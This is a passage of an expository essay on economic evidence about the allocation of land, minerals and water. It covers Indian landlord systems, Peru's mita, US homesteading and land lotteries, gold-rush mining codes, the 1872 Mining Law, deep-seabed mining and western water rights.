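Of the results that Iversen and colleagues retested, only the differences in wheat yields and fertiliser use hold, and only if the Central Provinces stay in the data. They did not retest the results for health and schools, which may also hold but depend on the same disputed coding. Banerjee and Iyer replied in 2013 with *Response to "A re-examination of Banerjee and Iyer"*.

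The evidence against the Permanent Settlement itself is even weaker. Banerjee and Iyer's results barely changed when they left out Bengal and Bihar, where it had been in force longest. When Iversen and colleagues separated the different tax systems, estimated overall yields were lowest in the Central Provinces, and districts with Bengal's system did slightly better than those where the British had taxed cultivators directly. The Central Provinces seem to have fallen behind for reasons that may have had little to do with landlords.

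In India, the rules that gave landlords their rights lasted about 160 years. Land was still more unequally divided in landlord areas at the end of British rule, but this inequality faded after independence. By 1987, household spending was more equal in the former landlord districts than elsewhere. Neither study followed landlord families after abolition, so neither shows whether the heirs stayed rich. Banerjee and Iyer looked instead for lasting effects on places after the original allocation had ended.

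### Large estates and forced labour in Peru

Large estates do not always leave a place worse off than its neighbours. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, a system of forced labour called the mita. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compared districts on either side of the mita boundary, using only a stretch in southern Peru where the land and people were alike on both sides. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also showed no difference there.

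In 2001, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower on the side that had supplied the miners. Stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common there.

The better-off side also had more large estates. Spanish officials had restricted these estates, called haciendas, where the mita applied, because they did not want landowners competing with the mines for workers. Communities there held land in common. After the mita ended, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and outsiders seized much of their land. Hacienda owners had secure titles and enough influence to get roads built. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but the roads remained, and small farmers still use them to reach markets.

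Dell argues that secure small farms, the usual alternative to large estates in debates about land inequality, were not an option in colonial Peru. She does not claim that hacienda owners meant to help anyone else. Her comparison shows only that districts with estates did better than districts under the mita, which imposed more than two centuries of forced labour. It can't separate the benefit of estates from the harm of forced labour, because the same boundary divided the districts with estates from those under the mita.

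The owners' interests may help explain why large estates seem to have had different effects. Hacienda owners had crops to sell, so they wanted roads. Many Indian landlords lived in cities and only collected rents, and most of Prince Edward Island's proprietors never came to the island. Such owners gained less from a new road or school, so they would have had less reason to press for one.

The estates themselves lasted a long time in Peru. Haciendas were more common outside the mita area in 1689 and remained so in 1940, more than a century after the mita ended.

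## Homesteads, land runs and land lotteries in the United States

The United States gave away land it had taken from Native nations. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 forced nations east of the Mississippi to move west to Indian Territory, much of which later became Oklahoma. Georgia evicted the Creeks and then the Cherokee, whose forced march west became known as the Trail of Tears. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2010) cites research showing that, before their removal, Cherokee corn production compared favourably with that of white farmers in parts of Georgia and Virginia. By the 1880s, settlers also wanted the land in Indian Territory.

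### The Homestead Act in practice

Supporters of a national homestead law first tried to pass one in 1846, according to Broadstreet's *A Short Political-Economic History of Property Rights in the American West*, and succeeded in 1862. The Homestead Act charged only a small fee for 160 acres, but it required settlers to live on the land and farm it for five years. Many could not manage this. Settlers abandoned up to 45 per cent of claims, according to Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues (2025) in *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children*. Others bought their plots before the five years were up.

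Abandoned claims went back to the federal government. On Prince Edward Island, the proprietors had received title first and promised to bring settlers later, so enforcing the promise meant taking land from its owners. A homesteader who left early had no title to lose, which probably made the American use condition much easier to enforce.

Homesteading continued long after the 1860s. About 69 per cent of the homesteads issued between 1862 and 1960 date from 1895 to 1930. Few people filed claims after 1934, though the law stayed in force until 1976.

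The Act's benefit to the poor is less clear. Settlers needed money for tools, animals and food before the first harvest. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty?*, cite the historian Paul Gates, who argued that small settlers often lacked capital and that richer buyers probably outbid them or bought them out. They also cite evidence that Midwestern farm workers were about as likely to be landless in 1880 as in 1860. New arrivals without land may have hidden some of the Act's effect, but the Act clearly did not turn most farm labourers into owners.

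### The Oklahoma runs

At noon on 22 April 1889, a gunshot opened the Unassigned Lands, part of Indian Territory that the government had not assigned to any tribe. Settlers raced in on horses and in wagons, and each plot went to the first person to claim it. The economists Douglas Allen and Bryan Leonard describe this as the first of six land giveaways in what is now Oklahoma, five by run and one by lottery (*How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?*, 2020).

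A race with a fixed start needs policing, because starting early is easier than outrunning the other claimants. Some people sneaked in before the noon start and hid near the plots they wanted. The law barred these "Sooners" from claiming land, but someone had to prove that they had entered early, and the disputes went on for years.

Using land records and censuses, Allen and Leonard found that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the number of people who rushed (*How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?*). The newspapers had described enormous crowds and thousands of disappointed people.

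In work published in 1983 and 1990, the economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill criticised homesteading for making people race and so waste much of the land's value. Evidence from Oklahoma partly supports them. Allen and Leonard's *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 claims and finds that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier. It concludes that competition used up potential rent.

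We can't tell from this what share of the rent was lost. If fewer people raced than the newspapers claimed, the total spent on racing was probably smaller too. The fixed start also limited the waste, because nobody could legally settle the Unassigned Lands before the date the government had chosen. In Haddock's model, by contrast, settlers arrive years too early and live through a long run of bad years.

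Douglas Allen has long defended homesteading on different grounds. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026) argues that the Act rushed millions of people into particular areas and so established American control there without military force. If the government wanted disputed land settled quickly, it benefited from early settlement, because the settlers bore the cost of farming too soon and the government needed fewer soldiers.

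The argument better explains how the United States held land than how it acquired it, which was often by force against the people who lived there. It fits the early decades of homesteading best. By 1895 the Civil War and most of the fighting with Native nations were over, yet most homesteads were still to come. The government's savings did not benefit Native nations, because a territory full of settlers was much harder to recover.

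The government used a lottery for the last major opening, in southwestern Oklahoma in 1901, so entrants no longer gained anything from a faster horse or from hiding on a plot the night before. The land still went only to people who were eligible and had heard about the draw.

### Georgia's lottery of 1832

Georgia had turned to lotteries almost a century earlier because of corruption. In the 1790s, land companies bribed a majority of its legislature to let them sell vast tracts on the western frontier. Other speculators bribed local officials and sold claims to land that did not exist. The state wanted a method that was hard to rig (Bleakley and Ferrie 2012, *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*). Between 1805 and 1833 it held eight lotteries, which covered more than two thirds of its territory.

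The best evidence comes from Georgia's 1832 lottery for Cherokee land. Any white man aged 18 or over who had lived in the state for three years could have one draw, and a man with a wife or young children could have two. About 98 per cent of eligible men registered. Officials put roughly 85,000 name slips in one drum. In a second drum they put 18,309 slips, each giving the location of a 160-acre parcel, and enough blanks to make the two drums equal. They then drew one slip from each drum at a time.

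A winner paid an $18 fee and could sell his claim immediately. He did not have to live on the land or visit it. He could not legally occupy it until 1838, because the Cherokee were fighting their eviction in court, but hundreds of claims changed hands before then.

No complete list of entrants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie used the 1850 census to work out who had probably been eligible. They found 14,306 white men who had been at least 18 in 1832, had a child born in Georgia between 1829 and 1832, and had no children born elsewhere in those years. They then checked these men's names against a published list of winners. Winners and losers had similar characteristics before the draw. When Bleakley and Ferrie ran the same check on men from South Carolina, who could not have entered, those whose names matched a winner's were no richer than the rest.

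Matching by name still leaves errors. Each draw had slightly more than a one in five chance of winning, so a father with two draws had a chance of almost two in five. But only about a fifth of the men in the sample matched a name on the winners' list. Some of the men counted as losers were therefore probably winners, which would make the measured effects of winning too small.

Even so, the winners themselves gained a lot. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that a parcel was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850 dollars, close to the median wealth of the time. In 1850, eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $748 richer than losers, so the average winner had kept the value of his prize, though not necessarily the land. An unskilled labourer would have needed about five years to earn $748.

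In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie found that nearly all of the average gain appeared among the wealthier half of winners. The poorest third of winners were no better off in 1850 than the poorest third of losers. The census measured wealth in real estate and enslaved people, so winners may have held some of their gain from Cherokee land as enslaved people.

If a lack of money to start a farm had been all that kept poor men poor, a prize this large should have lifted many of them out of poverty. Bleakley and Ferrie think people differed in their ability to hold on to wealth, perhaps because they differed in farming skill, patience or willingness to take reckless risks. Their data cannot separate these explanations. The comparison also can't show how winning affected any particular man, because nobody knows how rich he would have been if he had lost.

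### Sons and grandchildren

The advantage did not last into the next generation. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they were no more likely to be literate or have better jobs. The grandchildren did not do better at school either.

If winners had divided their extra wealth among their children, each child would have been about $140 richer in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie can rule out a gain that large under reasonable assumptions about interest. They conclude that traits that run in families affected how children turned out more than money did.

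The wealth results have a weakness. Many of the sons were still young in 1860, and by 1870 Georgia had been through a war and the abolition of slavery, which ended one of the main forms of wealth that winners held. The results for literacy and occupation depend less on what happened to family property, and they also show no advantage.

The winners of the 1805 and 1807 lotteries did not use their gains to take control of the state that had allocated the land, either. More than one entrant in ten won land worth over half the median property wealth, but Poulos (2019), in *Land lotteries, long-term wealth, and political selection*, found that winners were no more likely than losers to run for office or hold it.

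### The plots outlasted the winners' advantage

Georgia's lotteries also fixed the size of farms. Surveyors divided each area into equal plots before the draw. The plot size varied by area, from 40 acres where people expected gold to 490 acres in the swampy southeast. In theory, owners could trade until every farm was the right size.

Landowners in Georgia moved away from the original plot sizes very slowly. One page of the 1830 tax records for Lowndes County lists 20 farms, ten years after the state had given out the land in 490-acre plots. Seven farms were still exactly that size, and another nine were simple multiples or fractions of it. In a district of Thomas County that straddled a boundary between 250-acre and 490-acre plots, about four in ten parcels on each side were still their original size after 34 years.

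Bleakley and Ferrie measured this over a longer period by comparing areas with different plot sizes, and by comparing the lottery counties with nearby counties that had used other methods. For 50 to 80 years after an area opened, an extra acre in the original plot meant about one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had halved by 1900 and disappeared only around the mid-twentieth century. They estimate that badly sized farms lowered land values by about 20 per cent in the late nineteenth century.

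Enlarging a farm was difficult because the extra land had to come from a neighbour. A farmer with 160 acres who wanted 240 had to buy half of the plot next door, which left his neighbour with only 80 acres. The neighbour might refuse to sell unless he could buy land from somebody else, who would then face the same problem. Selling a whole plot to a stranger was much easier.

Alabama also had a square grid, but the federal government sold land there as buyers came forward, and they could choose how much to buy while nearby plots were still empty. Near the land Georgia gave out in 1832, fewer than a fifth of Alabama sales up to 1842 were for exactly 160 acres. Selling land this way was slower than a lottery. Twenty years after the nearest Georgia lottery, at most two fifths of the land eventually sold in neighbouring parts of Alabama and Florida had found buyers. If Haddock is right about early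 settlement, some of that delay may have been useful.

The 20 per cent figure is less certain than the slow change in farm sizes. Bleakley and Ferrie call the paper preliminary, and their estimate assumes that farms in the neighbouring counties were close to the ideal size. The estimate has some support from a separate test, in which both farm sizes and land values still differed in 1930 across the boundary between 40-acre and 160-acre plots.

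Trade quickly undid the lotteries' equal shares, but took over a century to correct the plot sizes set by the grid. Weiman (1991), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, found that large slaveholders bought up prime cotton land, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil.

### Oil under the homesteads

Some Oklahoma homesteaders later gained much more by luck, when drillers found oil under plots they had claimed before anybody knew where the oil was. The landowner usually received an eighth of what the oil sold for. The way the Homestead Act distributed land therefore determined who would benefit from oil, which Congress had not been thinking about when it passed the Act.

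Ellsworth and colleagues compared homesteaders who had at least four wells on their land with neighbours in the same six-mile-square area who had none. The median income from oil was worth about 28 times a manual labourer's yearly earnings. By 1930, homesteaders with oil were 12 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force, and they were more likely to live in a town.

Their children also did better. Those who were under 18 when drillers found oil in the area received 1.1 more years of schooling and were 17 percentage points more likely to finish high school. Sons worked in occupations with 14 per cent higher typical incomes. By 1940, though, the children were no more likely than their neighbours' children to own a home.

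The prizes were very different, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those from Georgia. The median oil income was worth more than five times as much as a Georgia parcel, and the owner could collect it without working. A Georgia winner who kept farming still needed his children's help in the fields. Oklahoma in the 1910s and 1920s also had many more high schools.

The study's findings have changed between drafts. Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues (2023) originally reported no effect on education and a small increase in home ownership. The newer version locates wells more precisely and includes only homesteaders who obtained title, but it covers just 1,443 children, 201 of whom had parents with oil. Its schooling result is more credible because the effect was much smaller for children who were already in their late twenties when the oil came, an age when most people have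 finished their education.

### What a lottery leaves out

Georgia excluded enslaved people, free people of colour and Native Americans from the 1832 draw. Comparing winners with losers therefore shows what a parcel was worth to a man who was already eligible, but not what eligibility was worth.

Suppose that opening Cherokee land made every white family $200 richer, through cheaper land and more trade, and that winning a parcel added another $700. Comparing winners with losers would show only the $700, because both groups received the $200. Similarly, the grandchildren of winners and losers could be equally well off, but far ahead of the grandchildren of people who could not enter.

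Miller (2010), in *Free Land and Black Property Ownership*, cites tax data showing that Black property holdings in Georgia were one thirty-sixth of white holdings in 1880, the same year that the grandchildren of lottery winners and losers looked alike. Slavery explains much of this gap, so we cannot attribute it to the lottery rules. But the gap shows that we can learn little about inequality between groups from the lottery results.

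Miller looked for a place where freed people had been able to claim land, and found one in the Cherokee Nation, which had allowed slavery and joined the Confederacy. In an 1866 treaty, the nation gave the people its citizens had enslaved "all the rights of native Cherokees", according to History News Network. They could therefore claim unused land in the nation's public domain, and sell it to other citizens or leave it to their children. In the South, by contrast, proposals to give freed families forty acres and a mule failed.

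Black families in the Cherokee Nation and in the South had comparable wealth and skills in 1860, according to Miller's summary for the Hoover Institution (2022). By 1880, those in the Cherokee Nation owned more, and the racial gap in land and livestock was smaller there. Miller followed families to the 1900 census and found that those from the Cherokee Nation were still ahead in home ownership and occupation.

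The two places differed in more than land. Freed people in the Cherokee Nation were also citizens, and the federal government had given them farming supplies. Turtle Talk's *Cherokee Freedmen, 40 Acres, and a Mule* describes another of Miller's findings: 60 per cent of the nation's freed farmers had planted fruit trees by 1880, compared with 5 per cent of Black landowners in the South. Since both groups owned land, ownership alone cannot explain the difference. Freed people in the Cherokee Nation may have felt more confident that they would still be there when the trees bore fruit.

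Miller's comparison is a weaker test of cause and effect than a lottery, because chance did not determine which freed people would live under Cherokee law. But it comes closer to showing what happens when a whole group gains access to land.

### Allotment as a second taking

The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up land that Native nations held in common. The government gave individual members plots called allotments and opened the remaining land to homesteaders. Suppose a reservation has 100,000 acres and 300 residents, who receive an average of 100 acres each. The allotments take up 30,000 acres, leaving 70,000 for outsiders before any resident has sold a plot.

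The Dawes Act, like English enclosure, turned common land into private farms. But enclosure divided nearly all of the land among people who already had rights in the parish, while the Dawes Act treated any land not allotted to Native residents as surplus. Villarreal (2025), in *Black Gold*, says Congress intended the Act both to weaken Native nations politically and to open their land to white settlers.

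The Cherokee, the Creeks and three other nations in Indian Territory avoided allotment at first, but the Curtis Act of 1898 forced it on them. Each Creek citizen, including children and people whom Creeks had once enslaved, was entitled to 160 acres. The rules protected 40 of those acres from tax and sale for 21 years, and the other 120 for five. In 1904 Congress removed these protections from the 120 acres of each Black adult allottee, and in 1908 it removed them from those adults' remaining land and from all land allotted to Black children.

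Oil made some allotments much more valuable. In 1913 drillers struck oil on land belonging to Sarah Rector, an 11-year-old descendant of people enslaved by Creeks, and newspapers reported that she was earning $300 a day. Villarreal compared Black allottees who had oil with those who did not. Nearly all had received their land before the discoveries, and federal rules gave them almost identical contracts. Young people with oil stayed in school longer, later moved into white-collar work, and were more likely to own a home by 1940.

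Villarreal's results are strong evidence that wealth, at least in very large sums, could do much for freed people and their children despite so much discrimination. Many scholars had doubted that land or money could. Her results also make the schooling results for white homesteaders more believable, since she found a similar effect in a different group.

Oil also gave outsiders a reason to fight for the land, and a nominally equal share was worth less to people who could not defend it in court. Literary Hub's *Land, Oil, and Indigenous Identity* describes how an Oklahoma oilman named Page made much of his fortune by winning court battles over the allotment of a Creek boy, Tommy Atkins.

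Restrictions on sale could prevent some of these losses, but they could also discourage building. On the Agua Caliente reservation in California, the federal government had assigned alternating blocks of similar land to the tribe and to a non-Indian owner. The tribe's blocks had very few houses while federal rules restricted selling, mortgaging and leasing the land. After the government relaxed the rules in 1959, housing and property values caught up with those on the neighbouring blocks, according to Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*. Permission to lease was especially useful because it let owners profit from building without giving up the land.

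## Mining claims, from the California gold rush to the deep seabed

A gold miner in California in 1850 could lose his claim by leaving it for a week, whereas a homesteader who stayed on his farm for five years owned it permanently.

James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill on 24 January 1848, nine days before Mexico signed the treaty that ceded California to the United States. On 12 February the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. He could hardly have enforced new ones, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted to dig for gold.

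Sutter tried to secure the gold for himself. He promised the Native people nearby $200 a year in goods to respect his property, then asked Mason for a right to the land around the mill (Umbeck 1977, *The California Gold Rush*). Mason refused. Sutter and Marshall, the first to claim California's gold, still charged miners up to half of what they found. They later cut the charge to a third, and gave it up in the summer of 1848, when a party from Oregon refused to pay and the two men had nobody to enforce their claim.

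### The rules of the camps

Other early miners had no exclusive rights either. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, tells of a man who struck gold while digging a hole for a tent pole and soon had some forty picks at work around him. By 1849 custom let a miner keep the spot he was working, and tools left in the hole meant he was coming back. By the end of that year new arrivals had brought California's population to about 107,000, and miners in one district after another met and voted on a written code.

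The first codes allowed claims of 10 to 15 feet square, about the size of the hole a miner would have dug anyway. Some later codes allowed larger claims. At Jackass Gulch a claim could be 100 feet square, but if there was enough water to wash the gold, a miner who left the claim for five days without a good excuse lost it.

Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, counted the provisions of 52 codes written between 1850 and 1852. All 52 limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims one person could take up, and 42 required the holder to work the claim. The usual limit was one claim each, though many camps let a miner buy another. Only ten gave the discoverer of a deposit a bonus, typically one extra claim.

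According to *Stephen J. Field and Public Land Law Development in California, 1850-1866*, the camps adopted these limits because early prospectors had tried to hold enormous tracts and rent them out.

### Force, fairness and turnover

The economist John Umbeck thought the codes reflected a balance of force. Without an agreement, miners would have had to fight for land. If they were about equally good with guns, the larger side would usually have won, so a majority vote gave the same result without the fighting. On one crowded river bar, newcomers outnumbered the men who had already taken large claims, and the early claimants could not stop them from voting to cut every claim to forty feet.

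In a 1981 book, Umbeck applied the same reasoning to the size of claims. He argued that a miner would fight for more ground until the extra gold was worth less than the mining time he lost by fighting, and that the codes adopted the size that fighting would have produced. McDowell objects that when everyone has a gun, nobody measures the harm of a fight in lost working hours. She also cites Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson, who found that Americans almost never fought each other over claims and attribute this to a shared sense of fairness.

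Umbeck's explanation is consistent with the lack of fighting, since miners had no reason to fight if they expected a vote to produce the same result. But miners who cared about fairness would also have chosen equal claims, so the codes alone can't show which explanation is right. American ideas of fairness probably weren't essential, since McDowell describes similar claims in modern gold rushes in Brazil and elsewhere, among miners who had never heard of California's rules. She attributes these claims to the gold being near the surface, where anyone with simple tools can get it.

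According to Clay and Wright, miners were searching for a few very rich deposits, so in practice a man usually worked a claim just long enough to find out that it was poor, then moved on. Somebody else could then "jump" it. Clay and Wright say that taking over a claim that counted as abandoned was the most common way to get one, although "jumping" now suggests theft. A miner who wanted his old claim back had to prove that he had kept to the work rule.

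Seven of the nine articles in the code for Poverty Hill and two neighbouring camps limited what claim holders could have or set conditions for keeping it. Miners without claims could vote at the meetings, and would probably not have supported rules that let the first arrivals keep everything. *Order Without Law*, Clay and Wright's original paper on the codes, concludes that they dealt with claim jumpers as much as with holders, and that this led to constant insecurity and litigation.

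Umbeck had described claims as much more secure. Miners paid thousands of dollars for some claims and spent hundreds of thousands on ditches and sluices, which they would not have done if anyone could take the ground from them. Both accounts can be right if a claim was fairly safe while its holder worked it and very unsafe once he stopped. Miners argued in court over what counted as stopping, and judges had to rely on custom because only four of the 52 codes defined abandonment.

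The limits did not keep mining small for long. Kanazawa shows in *Efficiency and/or Fairness* that miners worked in teams almost from the start, because sluices and river dams needed several men, and that codes let them combine or buy claims. Miners also extended the first-come rule to the water they used. Equal claims did not make miners equally rich, and McDowell says most lost money even at the height of the rush. Early arrivals had the best chance of finding rich ground, but they could not hold the rest of the district while they looked.

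### Who could not claim

These rules mainly protected white Americans, who seldom fought each other but drove other ethnic groups out of the diggings by force. This fits Umbeck's theory rather well, since miners voted when the sides were evenly matched and used violence when one side was stronger.

Eight of the 52 codes restricted foreigners. In April 1850 California also began charging every miner who was not a citizen $20 a month. Merchants and newspaper editors protested, and the state repealed the tax the following year, then brought it back in 1852 at $3. Chinese miners came to pay most of it. An 1854 court ruling barred them from testifying against white people, so a Chinese miner might have no way to defend a claim in court.

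Native Californians lost access to gold, and many lost their lives. In 1848 many of them worked for white miners or sold the gold they found, and some traders cheated them by weighing it with extra-heavy weights. The state later reimbursed miners for the cost of fighting Native people. Umbeck describes this fighting as self-defence, but many historians now describe it as part of a campaign of killing. Violence, disease and hunger reduced California's Native population from perhaps 150,000 before the gold rush to about 30,000 in 1870.

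### What Congress kept and what it dropped

From 1824 the federal government leased lead mines on its land around Galena, Illinois, for a royalty of 10 per cent of output. By the 1830s many miners and smelters had stopped paying, and the government could not make them. California was much farther from Washington, and although Congress discussed licences, leases and auctions for the gold fields, it adopted none of them. The new western states then sent representatives to Congress who opposed anything that might slow mining or take money out of the region.

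The mining laws Congress passed in 1866, 1870 and 1872 largely confirmed what miners were already doing. Under the Mining Law of 1872, a person who discovers a valuable deposit of gold, silver, copper or another "hardrock" mineral on open federal land can locate a claim by marking its boundaries and recording it. Holders originally had to do $100 worth of work a year to keep a claim, but most now pay an annual fee instead. They pay the federal government no royalty on the minerals they extract.

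The law also let the holder buy the land itself, for $5 an acre if the mineral was in a vein and $2.50 an acre if it was in loose gravel. The government's deed to the land is called a patent.

Congress kept the camps' first-come rule but dropped most of the limits on early claimants. A claim could now cover about 20 acres, almost 4,000 times the area of a claim 15 feet square. One person could hold any number of them. Someone who bought the title could leave the land idle forever, though in most camps he would have lost the claim within days for doing so.

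### Barrick Goldstrike

In May 1994 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt signed over about 1,950 acres of Nevada to American Barrick Resources, a Canadian company. The Roanoke Times' *Mine Firm Will Get the Gold* reported that Barrick paid $5 an acre, or $9,765 in total, for land that held an estimated $10 billion in gold. Babbitt called the deal a rip-off, but he accepted that the application was valid, and a federal judge had ordered him to act on it, according to High Country News' *Babbitt attacks mining's gold heists*.

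The $10 billion was the value of the gold before the costs of mining it, so it was not the rent. A ton of ore yielded only a third of an ounce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Every Mine a Gold Mine*, and The Northern Miner's *Barrick's Goldstrike granted patents* reported that Barrick had already spent $1 billion on the mine. Barrick had also bought the property in the 1980s, so some of the gain had probably gone to earlier owners.

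If extracting the gold cost 70 per cent of what it sold for, the rent would be $3 billion. A royalty of 5 per cent of sales would have brought the government $500 million and left Barrick $2.5 billion before tax.

Barrick would have paid no royalty even without the patent, because the 1872 law charges none on any claim. The patent protected it against a change in the law. Congress could put a royalty on minerals the government still owned, but Barrick now owned these outright.

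### Why the law has lasted

Congress came close to changing the law around the time of the Barrick sale. Both chambers had passed reform bills in 1993, but their negotiators could not agree on a single version before the elections of November 1994. A royalty and new environmental rules were among the obstacles. In 2007 the House passed a bill setting a royalty of 8 per cent on new mines and 4 per cent on existing ones, but the Senate never voted on it.

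Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to charge the royalty on sales or on profit. Suppose a mine sells $100 million of metal a year and spends $90 million producing it. A royalty of 8 per cent of sales takes $8 million, most of the mine's profit, while 8 per cent of profit takes only $800,000. Depending on how it is charged, a rate that looks modest can close a poor mine or raise almost nothing from a rich one. A mining lawyer testifying to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee listed the form of the royalty among the open questions, along with how to give investors secure rights if they can no longer buy the land.

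Politics also favours existing holders. A royalty would cost a few companies and mining districts a great deal, while each taxpayer would gain very little. Oil, gas and coal companies pay royalties on public land, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior, so charging for minerals is practical, but the hardrock companies had a much older exemption to defend.

In the autumn of 1994 Congress stopped the government from accepting new patent applications, though some already well advanced could continue. By 1996 Babbitt had signed 32 patents for minerals worth more than $15.3 billion, most of it at Goldstrike. Congress has to renew the halt every year, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The Claim-Patent System* explains, and it did so through 2025.

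The rest of the law appears to have been unchanged as of late 2026. Companies can still locate claims and mine them without paying a federal royalty, but they can't buy the land. Courts have also continued to interpret the law in favor of mining companies. In June 2024 a federal appeals court upheld rules that set no fixed limit on how many extra plots a company can claim for a mine's processing plants and waste, according to Steptoe (2024), the law firm that represented Barrick in the case.

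### Two sites for every one

Potato-sized lumps called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, cover much of the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. The area, called the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, is outside any country's waters. By the 1970s several governments and groups of companies were exploring it, and poorer countries feared that those with the technology would take the best ground first.

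The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and provided for an International Seabed Authority to hand out mining rights. Those who had already spent money on exploration wanted assurance that they would not lose it, so a resolution adopted with the Convention gave priority to "pioneer investors". To qualify, most had to have spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983. A pioneer could get exclusive rights to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, but had to give back as much as half of that over eight years.

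Pioneers also had to follow a rule that still applies to nodules. An applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or its own mining enterprise, and the applicant gets the other.

Suppose a company has found one site worth 100 and another worth 60. Under first possession it would claim both. If it offers them as the two halves of its application, the Authority will keep the better one and leave the company with 60. If it redraws the boundary so that each half is worth 80, it will get 80 whichever half the Authority picks. The company therefore has a reason to divide the ground evenly.

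The rule works only if the Authority can tell which half is better. The applicant must hand over its survey data, because it could gain by making the poor half look rich. Early applicants still have an advantage under the rule, because they choose which part of the ocean to divide, and a latecomer may find that both halves of every good area have been taken.

Reserved sites have gone to private businesses as well as governments. In 2011 Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored a company called Nauru Ocean Resources for an exploration contract on reserved ground. The company, now owned by the Canadian firm The Metals Company, needed a developing country's support, but it obtained ground that earlier explorers had surveyed and had to give up.

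### The American route

The United States never joined the Convention. Under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, it claims the right to license American companies to mine in international waters. Priority goes to whoever first files an application that substantially meets the requirements, and applicants do not have to offer a second site.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs this system, to speed up its reviews. The same month, The Metals Company, whose plans had stalled while the Authority tried to finish its mining rules, applied through an American subsidiary to mine about 25,000 square kilometres. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together, and The Metals Company's new application covered about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Marine Technology News'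 *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026).

NOAA moved quickly but had not issued the company a licence or permit by late November 2026. In May it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). Despite the article's title, certification only allows the environmental review to begin. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

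The application to mine is at an earlier stage. NOAA now expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify it, after missing its end-of-October target (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). Other companies have also applied. In June, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said that NOAA had found its application in substantial compliance (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

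An American permit would protect The Metals Company from other American applicants, but the Convention bars its members from recognising mining rights acquired outside its rules. This could become a practical problem because the company is considering processing plants overseas, and most countries belong to the Convention.

In its own waters, the United States has used an auction instead. On 19 November 2026 it offered leases on 31.5 million acres of seabed off American Samoa, almost the area of England. Two companies attended, but only Wetstone bid, and it won provisional rights to the whole area at the minimum price of $6 million. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that environmental groups have vowed to stop the deal.

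Wetstone's price comes to 19 cents an acre, far less than Barrick paid, but nobody knows whether the minerals are worth mining. NOAA's expedition there this year brought up only about 25 nodules. The terms are also less generous to the miner than those of 1872. According to *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry* (van Dyke, 2026), the leases run for an initial 20 years and give the government a royalty of 2 per cent for the first five years of production and 5 per cent after that.

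## Water rights by seniority in the American West

California's miners often had to bring water from streams miles away, and they applied the same first-come rule to water that they used for gold. The custom developed into prior appropriation, the rule most of the western United States now uses to divide river water.

Each right under this rule has a date and an amount. In a shortage, the user with the earliest date receives the full amount before the next user receives anything. Lawyers call the early rights senior and the later ones junior. A holder who stops using the water for long enough can lose the right.

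Suppose a hay farmer claims 50 units of a river in 1860, a fruit grower claims 30 in 1870 and a town claims 40 in 1880.

| River's flow | Hay farmer (1860) | Fruit grower (1870) | Town (1880) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If all three shared a shortage in proportion to their claims, a flow of 80 would give them about 33, 20 and 27 units. Under prior appropriation, the town gets nothing. If the three flows are equally likely, on average the hay farmer receives his full claim, the fruit grower two thirds and the town one third. A unit of the 1860 right is therefore worth at least three times as much as a unit of the town's, and probably more, because water is most valuable in dry years.

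### From mining ditches to state law

American courts had inherited a different rule, called riparian rights, from England. Under it, only people who own land along a stream may use its water, and their use must be reasonable. This works well enough in wet country, where few people need to carry water far.

In the early 1850s a man named Irwin dammed a creek in the California gold country and ran its water through a canal to miners elsewhere. Phillips and several others later took up claims on the banks and argued that they had a right to the creek's natural flow. The state's supreme court ruled for Irwin in *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855). Neither side owned the land, which was public, so the court protected the one who had come first.

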